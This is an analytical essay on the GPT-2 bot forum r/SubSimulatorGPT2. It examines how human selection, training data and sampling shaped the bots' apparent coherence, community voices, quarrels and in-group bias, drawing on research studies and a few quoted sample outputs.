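Before any thread appeared, disumbrationist had shaped the forum by choosing the subreddits and the launch hybrids. In the earlier r/slatestarcodex samples, disumbrationist had also filtered out top-level comments that consisted of the word "[removed]". Limiting each draw to the 40 most likely tokens, which disumbrationist called the normal way of generating text, automatically excluded less likely words. disumbrationist did not mention selecting the ordinary threads by hand.

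Readers did much more of the selecting. They could vote on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, and disumbrationist asked them to discuss the bots and point out good posts and comments on a companion forum, r/SubSimulatorGPT2Meta. A thread that did well there was more likely to reach somebody like Shane, whose tweet brought the forum to a wider public. Journalists then chose which threads to show their own readers. The A.V. Club featured the bots discussing cats and whether films were "dumb", and having "a spirited debate about food choices".

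Popular posts could also spread to other sites without any explanation that bots had written them. The Daily Dot reported in 2015 that 9Gag, a website that regularly took material from Reddit, had automatically republished a post from r/SubredditSimulator, leaving the site's commenters very confused.

This kind of selection makes the bots look more coherent than they are, because a long thread contains many chances for a good reply. If only one comment in ten is a fitting and funny answer to its parent, a thread of thirty comments has a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of containing at least one such answer. A reader who sees only screenshots of these comments and their parents could conclude that the bots nearly always reply coherently to each other. gotcha!'s article, which reprinted its own favourites, warned that posts were frequently incoherent.

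Selective sharing can make quarrels between bots seem more common than they were. Imagine 1,000 threads, of which 100 contain a good quarrel. If readers share 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, they share 10 quarrels and 9 other threads. Quarrels then make up more than half of the shared threads, although they were a tenth of what the bots wrote. The real rates are unknown, but the press did favour conflict. The A.V. Club's headline called the bots "just as fired up" as regular Reddit users.

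Experiments with machine-written poetry give some idea of how much human selection matters. Köbis and Mossink (2021) compared GPT-2 poems that people had helped to choose with others chosen without human help. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) stresses that participants found it hard to identify the poems people had helped to choose as machine-written. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports only small differences between the two kinds in quality ratings and how often participants recognised them. It also describes a haiku experiment in which machine-written poems with human intervention were rated the most beautiful, above those written by people.

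The poetry results suggest that selection helps, though perhaps only a little when people choose from a small batch. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 produced well over a thousand threads a month, and only a few became widely known, so selection probably had a larger effect there.

Readers sometimes picked out less coherent text. When disumbrationist posted the r/slatestarcodex samples, one reader's favourite was a passage that introduced a man as "a neighbor of GERALD SHANNON" and then kept repeating the phrase. gotcha!'s article quoted a line that a bot had attributed to *The Godfather*, about a KFC employee who builds a plane to bomb the Soviet Union. Clever replies and spectacular failures both spread, and dull comments were the least likely to. Diwan and colleagues avoided this selection bias by drawing 1,000 comments at random from each bot, so their comparison with the human subreddits is better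 evidence than any collection of favourites.

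## How closely the bots matched their communities

Diwan and colleagues tested whether a computer could tell which bot wrote a comment without seeing the account name, using comments by 108 of the bots. This should be possible if the bots had picked up their communities' voices. Almost all the comments date from before the January 2020 upgrade, while each bot still had its own model.

### Naming the bot behind a comment

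Diwan and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify the author of a single comment from its text. For each bot, they used 800 comments to train the classifier, another 100 to adjust it and 200 to test it. A random guess would be right once in 108 tries, or 0.9 per cent of the time.

A classifier works on numbers, and there are many ways to turn a comment into numbers. The table compares five of them, each combined with the same type of small neural network:

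| What the numbers describe | Right bot named first | Right bot in first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How predictable each word is | 6.3% | 23.7% |
| 220 measures, mostly of style | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| The meanings of the separate words | 27.2% | 54.1% |
| The whole comment, as represented by the language model RoBERTa | 34.8% | 62.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning RoBERTa on the task | 41.5% | 65.3% |

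Word predictability is useful for telling machine-written text from human text, but it barely helped tell one bot from another. Diwan and colleagues suspected that the bots' shared general training affected the word probabilities more than their fine-tuning did. The style measures, which come from research on identifying human authors, did only somewhat better. They include misspellings, word length and the frequency of small words such as "the".

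The larger gains came from numbers that represent meaning. RoBERTa is a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The fine-tuned version, with a different network on top, identified the right bot for 43.6 per cent of comments, 47 times the chance rate. The right bot was among its ten most likely candidates for 69.7 per cent of comments.

The bots therefore seem to have differed more in what they wrote about than in how they wrote. The bot for r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky stock-market bets, wrote in one comment that it would not buy any "puts" that week. Few other subreddits discuss puts, which are contracts that gain value when a share price falls. When the researchers plotted comments from a selection of bots on a two-dimensional map, r/wallstreetbets formed the most distinct cluster. The r/science and r/askscience bots lay close together, while r/socialism and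 r/conservative were far apart. Distances on such a map are only a rough guide to similarity. The researchers published no list of the bots that the classifier confused, but they were most likely bots with similar subjects.

The researchers also let the classifier abstain when its two leading candidates were close. It then correctly attributed 27 per cent of all the comments, and 87 per cent of the attributions it made were right. It must therefore have attributed about 31 per cent of the comments (27 ÷ 87). For the other 69 per cent, its best guess would have been right only about a quarter of the time. So roughly three comments in ten were clearly recognisable as coming from their subreddit, and most of the others were faintly recognisable at best.

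More training data improved the classifier's accuracy only up to about 400 comments per bot. Having fewer bots to choose from helped more. With ten, the classifier was right 61.7 per cent of the time, though chance alone would give 10 per cent.

Diwan and colleagues left out comments of five or fewer tokens and cut the others off at 75, because their graphics card had limited memory. A comment such as "I agree with this" could come from almost any bot, so accuracy over everything on the forum would probably have been lower than 43.6 per cent. The researchers did not test how accuracy varied with comment length.

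The way disumbrationist's program built threads may also have made the classifier's task easier. In three quarters of the threads, one bot wrote everything, so all the comments shared a subject. At 25 to 40 comments per thread, the average bot wrote about 70 to 110 such threads in this period, and its 800 training comments would include several from nearly every one. If the classifier had trained on six comments by the r/AskMen bot about a broken engagement, it could recognise a seventh by its topic without having learned anything general about r/AskMen. The researchers did not report keeping the training and test threads apart or scoring the mixed threads separately, so it is unclear how recognisable the r/Bitcoin bot, for example, was when it commented on a post about food.

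However, the result partly reflects the limits of a 2021 classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models single comments by very active Reddit users and asked for the username. Claude Fable 5.2 got 69 per cent right, without a list of candidates or access to the web. It did best with people whose writing had probably appeared often in its training data, which would not be true of most bots. Still, a short comment can evidently contain more identifying detail than older classifiers could use.

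### Shared vocabulary

To compare the bots with the people they imitated, Diwan and colleagues took 1,000 random comments from each bot and 1,000 from each human subreddit. They listed the different words in each sample, ignoring capitals and counting forms such as "bank" and "banks" as one word. They then measured the overlap between every two lists with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (number of words in both lists) ÷ (number of words in either list).

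The result is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Each bot's word list overlapped most with its own subreddit's, so fine-tuning had passed on the community's words. But the bots' lists also overlapped with one another much more than the human subreddits' lists did. The researchers presented these results as shaded grids without averages, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

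Diwan and colleagues attributed the extra overlap to this shared general training. There is another possible cause. The bots used fewer different words than people did, and they may mainly have lost the rare words that set communities apart. An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that two subreddits use 5,000 words each and have 2,000 of them in common. Their bots keep the 2,000 common words but only 1,000 of the 3,000 words peculiar to each subreddit:

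| Pair | Words in both | Words in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two subreddits | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| Their two bots | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| A bot and its own subreddit | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.60 |
| A bot and the other subreddit | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.33 |

Each bot is closer to its own subreddit than to the other bot's, and the two bots are twice as similar to each other as the two subreddits are. Both findings appear in the table, even though each bot uses only words that its community also uses.

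disumbrationist's limit of 40 candidates for each token would encourage a loss of this kind, because a rare piece of slang will often rank lower than that. If this was the main cause, some of the flattening came from a setting that disumbrationist could have changed, and the models may have learned more about their communities than their comments revealed.

Other measures followed the same pattern. Subreddits with long comments had bots with long comments, and the correlation across the 108 pairs was above 0.83 for every measure of length (1 would be a perfect match in ranking and proportion). Readability scores, which correspond roughly to years of schooling and rise with longer sentences and words, correlated at 0.84. But the bots as a group were harder to read, averaging 16.8 against 11.5 for people.

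This limits what a reader can infer from the bots' apparent identities. An r/socialism bot and an r/conservative bot wrote differently because their communities did, but the difference was smaller than between the people, at least in vocabulary. Similarities between bots are even less informative. When ten human communities adopt the same phrase, one has probably picked it up from another, whereas ten bots may all have learned it from GPT-2's original training text.

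Flattened writing can still be traced to its author. Desai and colleagues note that several recent studies found AI writing becoming more uniform, but Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A few reliable signs are enough to identify an author, even when authors share most of their vocabulary.

### Attitudes as well as words

The r/Bitcoin bot could use the community's terms correctly and still express opinions that its members would reject. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fine-tuning copies a community's attitudes, using American political tweets. The researchers counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then fine-tuned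 a separate copy of GPT-2 on each group's tweets, about 4.8 million per group.

The correct answers came from an April 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies, an academic survey project, which asked 3,080 adults to rate 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. Those rated included Donald Trump, labour unions and Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the public face of the American response to covid. All the tweets predated the survey.

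For each of the 30, both models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. Another program scored each completion as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the average score was the model's stance. A model that produced 500 positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative completions would have a stance of 0.3. If the Democratic model had the higher stance, the researchers predicted that Democrats would give the higher rating in the survey.

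The table shows the best result for each method:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Choose the side that mentions the name more often | 53.3% |
| Always answer "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Unmodified GPT-2, with a prompt naming the party | 77.3% |
| GPT-2's design, trained only on the tweets | 90.7% |
| Unmodified GPT-3, with a prompt naming the party | 93.3% |
| Average the sentiment of real tweets containing the surname | 93.3% |
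| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tweets | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly passed on partisan attitudes, but its advantage over the simpler methods was small. The fine-tuned models beat a search through real tweets by little more than one item out of 30, with each item worth 3.3 percentage points. The wording of the prompt made a bigger difference. When the prompt was only the name, without "is the", accuracy fell to 84.7 per cent, partly because many completions were too short to express a view.

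The fine-tuned models' typical error was on "White people", a group the two parties rated only 5.9 points apart, the second-smallest gap in the survey.

Jiang and colleagues also found that 65 per cent of the Republican model's completions for the best prompt, and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's, appeared word for word in the training tweets. To reduce repetition, they advised training for fewer rounds and changing how the model picks its words. Their models went through the tweets ten times, whereas a bot on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 probably trained for less than the equivalent of one pass through its file. The forum's bots would therefore have copied less, but they also had much less chance to learn their communities' opinions.

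An average stance can hide a lot of disagreement. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most probable next words were "liar" (3.0 per cent), "joke" (2.7 per cent) and "hero" (2.1 per cent). If it chose one of those three, it would choose "hero" more than a quarter of the time. The Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4 per cent. The difference between the communities is clear over 1,000 completions, but a reader who saw one comment from each model could easily confuse which model wrote which. Jiang and colleagues therefore advised drawing conclusions from statistical patterns rather than individual tweets.

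Two parties that dislike each other's politicians are also an easy case. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 had more than a hundred communities, many with no obvious opponent. *Reading Between the Tweets* (He, Rao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 20 Twitter communities, identified by the news outlets their users shared. Most of these communities mixed liberals and conservatives. The models had to produce rankings rather than choose between two sides, and the researchers scored these with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the right answer.

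Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.45 at best in predicting which communities liked a given person or group most. The researchers raised this to 0.50 by also training each model on tweets from communities that its own community often retweeted. The best score for predicting which people or groups a given community liked most was only 0.16, even though the researchers counted only the ten largest communities. The others had fewer than 500,000 tweets each, too few for the models to learn from. disumbrationist's files were about that size, although comments tend to be longer than tweets.

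The low scores may be partly due to how He and colleagues estimated the communities' real attitudes. Nobody had surveyed the 20 communities, so the researchers mixed the survey's liberal and conservative ratings in proportion to each community's tweets. If a community's views didn't fit any blend of the two parties, its model would be marked wrong even if it matched the community.

None of these experiments used the forum's own bots. But the forum's bots belonged to the same family of models as those in the experiments and were trained in a similar way, so they had probably picked up some of their communities' attitudes. This was probably most reliable where two communities often discussed the same topic and took opposite sides. It's much less likely that the r/AskMen bot reproduced all of r/AskMen's preferences in the right order.

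### A description in place of a training file

Fine-tuning requires many existing posts from a community. *Social Simulacra* instead gave GPT-3 only a short description of the community, so that designers could see how a planned subreddit might turn out before anyone joined it.

The designer of a subreddit writes its goal, its rules and about ten sample members, such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 expands these into 1,000 invented members. For each post, the program gives GPT-3 one member's description, the goal and the rules. For a reply, it adds the conversation so far. Half the time the reply comes from a new member, and otherwise it comes from one who has already commented. When a member returns, GPT-3 therefore has the same description and the earlier comments to work from, whereas the bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 had neither.

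For the test, the researchers chose 50 subreddits that had opened since GPT-3's release in June 2020, so the model could not have seen them in training. They copied each subreddit's goal and rules and had the program generate conversations. Paid participants first browsed the real subreddit. They then saw one real and one imitation conversation side by side and had to pick the real one, 100 times each. Four groups of 50 people judged different kinds of imitation:

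| Source of the imitation | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with goal, rules and invented members | 41% |
| GPT-3 without the members' descriptions | 34% |
| People paid to write as if on that subreddit | 32% |
| GPT-3 without the goal and rules | 21% |

A person who could not tell the difference would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The error rate for the full version was fairly close to that, mostly because of the goal and rules. Without them, the conversations were often generic or off topic.

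GPT-3 could sometimes write plausibly about topics missing from its training data, such as covid. When the researchers asked what covid-19 was, it described an amendment to the constitution of Brazil. Yet for a subreddit about covid vaccines, it produced a plausible exchange in which one member argued against vaccination, apparently by borrowing from older arguments about flu. It did worse with a subreddit for people with long-lasting covid symptoms, where the description provided less information.

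The judges were outsiders, however, and saw at most a post and a few replies. They judged whether a conversation was plausible for that kind of subreddit, which is an easier standard to meet than whether its members would have held those opinions. The paid human writers illustrate the difference, because judges picked out their comments more often than GPT-3's. A regular member might have noticed faults in the generated threads that an outsider could not.

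*CommunityLM* compares prompting and training more directly, because it also tests GPT-3 with the opening "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". GPT-3 reached 93.3 per cent with its best prompt and 83.3 per cent with the other three. Its errors with the best prompt concerned Asian people and Fauci. A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about a group, and GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, before covid made Fauci a partisan figure. The fine-tuned models were trained on tweets up to April 2020.

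Prompts of that generation could not capture finer distinctions. When he and colleagues told a small version of GPT-3 what percentage of the time it agreed with each party, its rankings of the 20 communities were close to random. Fine-tuning imitated a particular community better in detail, but prompting was far cheaper and worked for communities that did not yet exist.

### Tests of newer models

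Models have improved greatly since GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they now write fluent comments for almost any subreddit on request. Harder tests published in 2026 compared models with what specific communities did, and the results were mixed.

For *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected posts from 2020 in which members of 207 subreddits had shared articles about covid. For each post, they took up to five of the highest-voted direct comments as the community's reaction, which gave 9,947 comments on 2,166 articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then wrote one comment per post under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the article. The second added the subreddit's name. The third also added the subreddit's description of itself and required the model to reason about the community's values before writing.

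GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real or generated, with words such as "sarcastic" or "resentful". The researchers grouped similar tones together and classed each as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a tone as matching if it appeared among the real comments on that post:

| | Article only | With the name | With description and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 60% |
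| Attitude matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| Tone matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 40% | 37% |
| Tone matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 36% | 42% | 38% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63 per cent of the time. Choosing tones at random would match it 40 per cent of the time, and the community's own top comment matched it 68 per cent of the time, so the model's score is quite close to the practical maximum. But the model wasn't told which subreddit it was writing for, and it could reach that score by predicting how Reddit users in general would react to news about covid.

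Information about the community did help the models reproduce which subreddits were more negative than others and which resembled each other in tone, but it did not make them much better at predicting the reaction to a particular article. For example, about 22 per cent of real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37 per cent of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the article alone. In the third condition, the model's share fell to 22 per cent, but its exact matches with the real tones also fell, from 36 to 31 per cent.

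The benefits also varied by subreddit. Adding the name improved Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's match with the tone of 95 subreddits and worsened it for 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the match improved for 79 and worsened for 85. Wen and colleagues did not try to explain which communities gained. All the articles were about covid in 2020, so other subjects might produce a different pattern.

Both models were also too negative about articles that the real communities had not received badly. If that tendency is common, simulated communities will look more hostile than real ones. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported too much anger and too little joy when a much older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, imitated r/science users. That result is unreliable, because the signs of the paper's test statistics imply that the generated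 comments were less angry and more joyful than the real ones.

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 a profile of a subreddit, a post and about four possible replies, and asked which reply the community's votes had favoured. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. As with the forum's bots, recognising a community was easier than predicting what it would approve of. Given a set of replies and the community's preferences among them, GPT-4o identified the community from a list of candidates 84 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for small subreddits, which probably supply less training text.

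A thread can be unconvincing even when every comment in it is good. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated threads with 9,817 real ones from Reddit on 12 measures, including how often comments repeat each other's phrases, how many tell personal stories, how often replies disagree, how deep the replies go and how much comments vary in length. A set of simulated threads passed on a measure if neither of two statistical tests found a difference between it and a set of real threads. When two sets of real threads were compared in the same way, 94 per cent of the comparisons passed.

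Two existing simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI, passed between 0 and 17 per cent. In one typical failure, simulated commenters in a thread about being locked out of a streaming service agreed one after another that the app was "being weird again", in comments of almost equal length. In the real thread, one person described a workaround, another replied that it reduced the picture quality, and a third told everyone to pay for their own subscription.

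The pass rate for the researchers' own system, ThreadPDG, ranged from 58 to 100 per cent, depending on the subject and the model. In a separate test with 436 people, its threads were indistinguishable from real ones in 78.7 per cent of pairs. But ThreadPDG starts from a complete real thread, works out how the discussion developed, and plans a new one with similar branches and comment lengths. It then writes several drafts and combines the best parts, using statistics about the threads to choose. Yu and colleagues also sorted their threads by subject, such as cameras or health, rather than by community. A pass on cameras therefore means that the threads resemble Reddit discussions of cameras, which could mix the habits of several subreddits that a regular member would easily tell apart.

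## How the bots came to quarrel

In one exchange that Engadget described in 2019, the r/AdviceAnimals bot wrote a post titled "My reaction to my wife forced me to cut warehouse workers' Christmas bonus program." The r/atheism bot replied with a defensive rant against Donald Trump. The r/boardgames bot was more supportive ("I'm with you on this"), and the r/Mexico bot answered in Spanish. Engadget cited the exchange as an example of bots staying in character.

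The exchange may well be Markov output, in which case the r/atheism bot would have been just as likely to produce its rant under a post on any other subject. Even if GPT-2 wrote it, a rant about Trump has no obvious connection with a wife or a Christmas bonus, though a reader can supply one by imagining the poster as a mean employer who votes Republican.

The GPT-2 thread about used cars is better evidence, but its insult, "That's the dumbest thing I have ever read", would fit under almost any Reddit post. It shows that a bot could produce a hostile reply but reveals very little about the purpose of the hostility.

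### Infighting, mismatches and removal notices

In a subreddit-specific thread, the bots could seem to quarrel because the community they imitated quarrelled. People go to r/AmItheAsshole to ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, so many of its comments blame somebody. A model trained on those comments would write accusations and defences in turn. The thread of r/AmItheAsshole bots that gotcha! described would have contained blame even if the model had copied the community perfectly.

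Mixed threads added conflicts that none of the original communities had. Members of r/ShittyFoodPorn post pictures of awful meals and enjoy being rude about them, so "That looks disgusting" is close to a compliment there. The same words from that subreddit's bot would read as an attack under a post by the r/Bitcoin bot. Differences in subject could also make a bot seem contemptuous, since its reply might ignore the question.

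The bots also copied the language of moderation. Janelle Shane remarked that they kept trying to ban each other's posts, which fits what Reddit's archive contains. Gwern Branwen pulled 20 controversial r/politics comments from the archive for February 2019. One consisted only of "[deleted]", which Reddit displays when a user takes down a comment, and another only of "[removed]", which it displays when a moderator does. Readers who saw a copied removal notice under another bot's post could easily take it for an attempt at censorship.

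### The culture war thread

Before SubSimulatorGPT2 opened, disumbrationist had already trained GPT-2 on r/slatestarcodex, the forum for the blog Slate Star Codex, where members argued constantly. The most emotional topics, such as Trump, gender and race, began to take over the forum. In an essay read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), the blog's author, Scott Alexander, explains that the moderators moved these topics into a single thread, known as the culture war thread, so that nobody else had to read them.

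Its regulars disagreed about politics but argued in the same elaborate way. They quoted the sentence they were answering, said how sure they were of their claims, and added links to key phrases. disumbrationist posted samples from the model after about 20,000 and 70,000 training steps, and it had learned all of these habits.

One sample described a politician called "The Bert Sander", whose campaign resembled that of his father, who was twice his age. The words "not even a particularly good politician" were a link, and a reader joked that GPT-2 had learned not to make unsubstantiated claims. Another comment listed eight numbered links about a lecture by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, with a careful note about where they had come from, although the articles did not exist. The model left out the closing brackets of Wikipedia links, as members often did.

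The model also generated complaints about the thread itself. One comment said that the thread was often a mess but that it was "not at all awful to have it be as bad as it is". Another objected that discussion about the thread was crowding out everything else. A third, about moderation, warned that offensive remarks set the group back "a step or two in the right direction". One reader asked, "do we really do this much meta?"

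Several members recognised themselves. One wrote that you don't realise "how trope-riddled a community's language is" until a program reproduces it, and another called the model "a magic mirror that removes all the respectability from one's writing". A third read a few pages of samples, went back to the real thread and had trouble following what people were saying. Their reactions show that members mostly noticed the manner of arguing. They are not a fair test of how good the copy was, because these readers knew which community the model had copied.

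The bots' positions were much less consistent than their manner. In one thread, a comment mentioned a book on its author's wish list. The next comment advised against buying it, and the one after that read, "Yeah, good book." In another thread, a comment quoted the claim that something "should have been reported on the internet" and demanded an explanation. The reply was, "I don't think the dog should have been reported on the internet." A person who had made the claim would have defended it, or at least noticed the change of mind. The model reproduced the usual form of such an exchange, a challenge followed by a firm answer.

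Another Reddit user tried something similar, training the smallest GPT-2 on only the most controversial comments from the culture war threads. The model's sentences had roughly the right grammar but made very little sense. In one passage about students, 7 were boys (58 per cent) and 6 were male (179 per cent). Branwen judged the model overfitted, meaning it had learned the details of a few examples instead of patterns that would carry over to new text. There were too few threads, the user had taken only the top five controversial comments, and many of those were empty because they had been deleted. Another reader guessed that the collection held far fewer than a thousand comments.

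Branwen advised taking comments from political subreddits across the spectrum. r/politics alone had 82,168 comments marked as controversial in February 2019. Branwen also suggested keeping only comments with scores above 20 or below −20, since these had either delighted the writer's own side or enraged the other. The training code could only make a model's output more like its examples and had no way to mark text to avoid, so the examples had to be as inflammatory as possible.

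Following this advice would have produced a bot that wrote far angrier comments than disumbrationist's. The anger would have come from filtering the training data, before the bot had exchanged comments with any other bot.

### Why one hostile reply leads to another

The route from a community's arguments to a bot's insult has only a few steps. Suppose the r/Bitcoin training file contains 10,000 comments with a reply. Of these, 1,000 call bitcoin a scam, and 600 of them get a hostile answer. The other 9,000 are about other things, and 450 of them get a hostile answer:

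- P(hostile reply | the comment calls bitcoin a scam) = 600/1,000 = 60 per cent
- P(hostile reply | any other comment) = 450/9,000 = 5 per cent

The model therefore predicts replies to a comment about scams better if it gives more probability to openings such as "You clearly don't understand". It can predict these openings from the words before the reply, without a rule about defending bitcoin.

Later, the forum's program gives the model a post with similar wording. If the model has learned the pattern well, hostile openings have a combined probability of about 60 per cent. When the program draws one, such as "You clearly don't understand", the rest of the comment tends to continue in the same tone and grow into an argument.

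A warning about telephone scams from another subreddit's bot might share enough words with a post about bitcoin to set off a defence of bitcoin. Readers would see an unprovoked attack.

Hostility could also spread from one comment to the next, since on Reddit an insult is more likely than a polite remark to get an insult back. Suppose that a tenth of the answers to polite text are hostile, and half of the answers to hostile text. If the post is polite, the chance that a branch of three comments is hostile throughout is

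0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or one in 40. If each comment had a one-in-ten chance of being hostile whatever came before it, the figure would be one in 1,000. With five such branches in every thread and a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes, the forum would have produced six to nine of these three-comment rows a day.

These figures are invented, but the mechanism needs only a model that has learned how people answer insults and a program that shows it the insult, and the forum had both. The result is an imitated quarrel, which reads as a dispute because the model has learned how disputes are written, though the bots have nothing at stake.

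### Joining in with an insult

A reply to an offensive comment can also agree with it. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied how often people and language models did this on Reddit. They collected 2,000 threads from May to October 2019, about the time r/SubSimulatorGPT2 became popular. Half were a random sample, and the other half ended in a comment that a classifier had marked offensive. Some threads came from all over Reddit and some from subreddits with a reputation for abuse.

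The researchers had two models, GPT-3 and DialoGPT, add a reply to each thread. DialoGPT has the same design as GPT-2, and one version was almost exactly the size of the model disumbrationist used. Its makers had trained it on 147 million Reddit comment threads. Five paid workers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the earlier ones.

Reddit users agreed with 42 per cent of the offensive comments they answered, but only 13 per cent of the inoffensive ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. The researchers suspected that Reddit users mostly reply to an offensive comment only when they share its view. DialoGPT had to answer every thread in the experiment. It agreed more with offensive comments because such agreement was common in its training data.

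Open disagreement was rarer than the press coverage of bot forums might suggest. Across the pairs of comments that Baheti and colleagues labelled, there were roughly four agreements for every disagreement, and far more pairs in which the later comment did neither. In a further test, people judged replies to 250 offensive threads:

| Source of the reply | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral | Offensive itself |
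|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| Facebook's Blender chatbot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |

DialoGPT agreed with an offensive comment about three times as often as it disagreed. Blender, which Facebook had trained on polite conversations, was the least offensive of these models but agreed the most. It often began with something like "I know right?", even in reply to an insult to women.

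If the community bots behaved in the same way, an offensive post was more likely to get support than opposition, and several bots might have seemed to gang up on a common target. Apparent alliances and feuds would then have the same explanation. However, the experiment didn't test any of the forum's bots, and DialoGPT was trained on text from across Reddit. A bot for a strictly moderated subreddit probably had much less offensive text to copy.

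The experiment also helps explain why the bots' insults could seem so personal. The models directed offensive replies more often at individuals than at demographic groups, while people insulted both. DialoGPT still produced offensive replies even though its makers had removed threads with offensive phrases before training it. Only 3 per cent of those replies contained profanity, compared with 66 per cent of Reddit users' offensive replies.

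### Sentences about "us" and "them"

Hostility towards outsiders can also appear in a model's text when nobody has said anything offensive. Social psychologists have found that people tend to favour their own group and distrust others, even when the groups are based on something as slight as a preference for one of two painters. To find out whether language models' sentences followed the same pattern, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are" in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, first posted in 2023.

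Each model produced at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind, and another program classed them as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then calculated two odds ratios, with adjustments for the length and variety of the sentences:

- In-group solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is positive.
- Out-group hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the odds that a "We are" sentence is negative.

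The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 40 per cent of the "We are" sentences were positive, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If 25 per cent of the "They are" sentences were positive, the odds would be 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Solidarity would then be 2, and a model that treated the two groups alike would score 1.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three families of models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, on American partisan tweets from an earlier study. They trained for a single pass through the data. The table gives the pooled results:

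| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from four large web collections | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models that simply continued the words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| The three families before fine-tuning | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The three families after partisan fine-tuning | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Ordinary web text already had both biases, and most models reproduced them at about the human level. Training on partisan tweets increased both sharply, especially the hostility. If a fifth of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 1.83 would mean that 31 per cent of its "They are" sentences were negative, and a ratio of 6.50 would mean 62 per cent. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 completed one sentence as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The version trained on Democratic tweets produced "They are just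 as despicable as Trump supporters."

The researchers then removed sentences from the tweets to see which ones caused the change. They trained the smallest GPT-2 once on everything, three times after removing half of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences or both, and three times after removing all of them. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the biases further, and removing all of both brought them down to about the level of the original GPT-2, or below it. This is strong evidence that the hostility came from the text, since the model and the training method stayed the same.

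*Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, traces the biases to the training objective, which takes no account of truth. The "as if" matters because "we" in a model's output doesn't refer to any particular group unless the context supplies one, and neither does "they". The model has learned that people tend to write kinder things after "we" than after "they".

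Bots for openly political subreddits very probably had a similar bias, because disumbrationist trained the same kind of model in the same way. The study gives no reason to expect it from a bot for r/boardgames. Where the bias existed, it was against the people the community complained about, not the other bots on the forum, which were not in the training text.

Later models are milder, but the pattern persists. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions or to suit people's preferences were generally less biased. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, repeated the test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, with 297,600 responses. Nearly all the models favoured "we" over "they", but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, a small effect. The models without instruction training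 were noticeably more hostile to outsiders than kind to insiders.

Instruction training had less effect on toxicity, a separate score for rude or disrespectful language, and the gap between "we" and "they" often remained. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the type of outsider mattered. Written Mandarin has a separate plural "they" for women, and in several models this form led to more toxic sentences than the ordinary one.

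In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias inside four models, including two versions of GPT-2. A language model consists of many small units that pass numbers to one another. The researchers swapped the numbers on single connections for those the model produced with a different prompt, such as one with "they" in place of "we", and estimated how much each swap would change the sentiment of the next word. A small share of the connections, mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, accounted for most of the effect.

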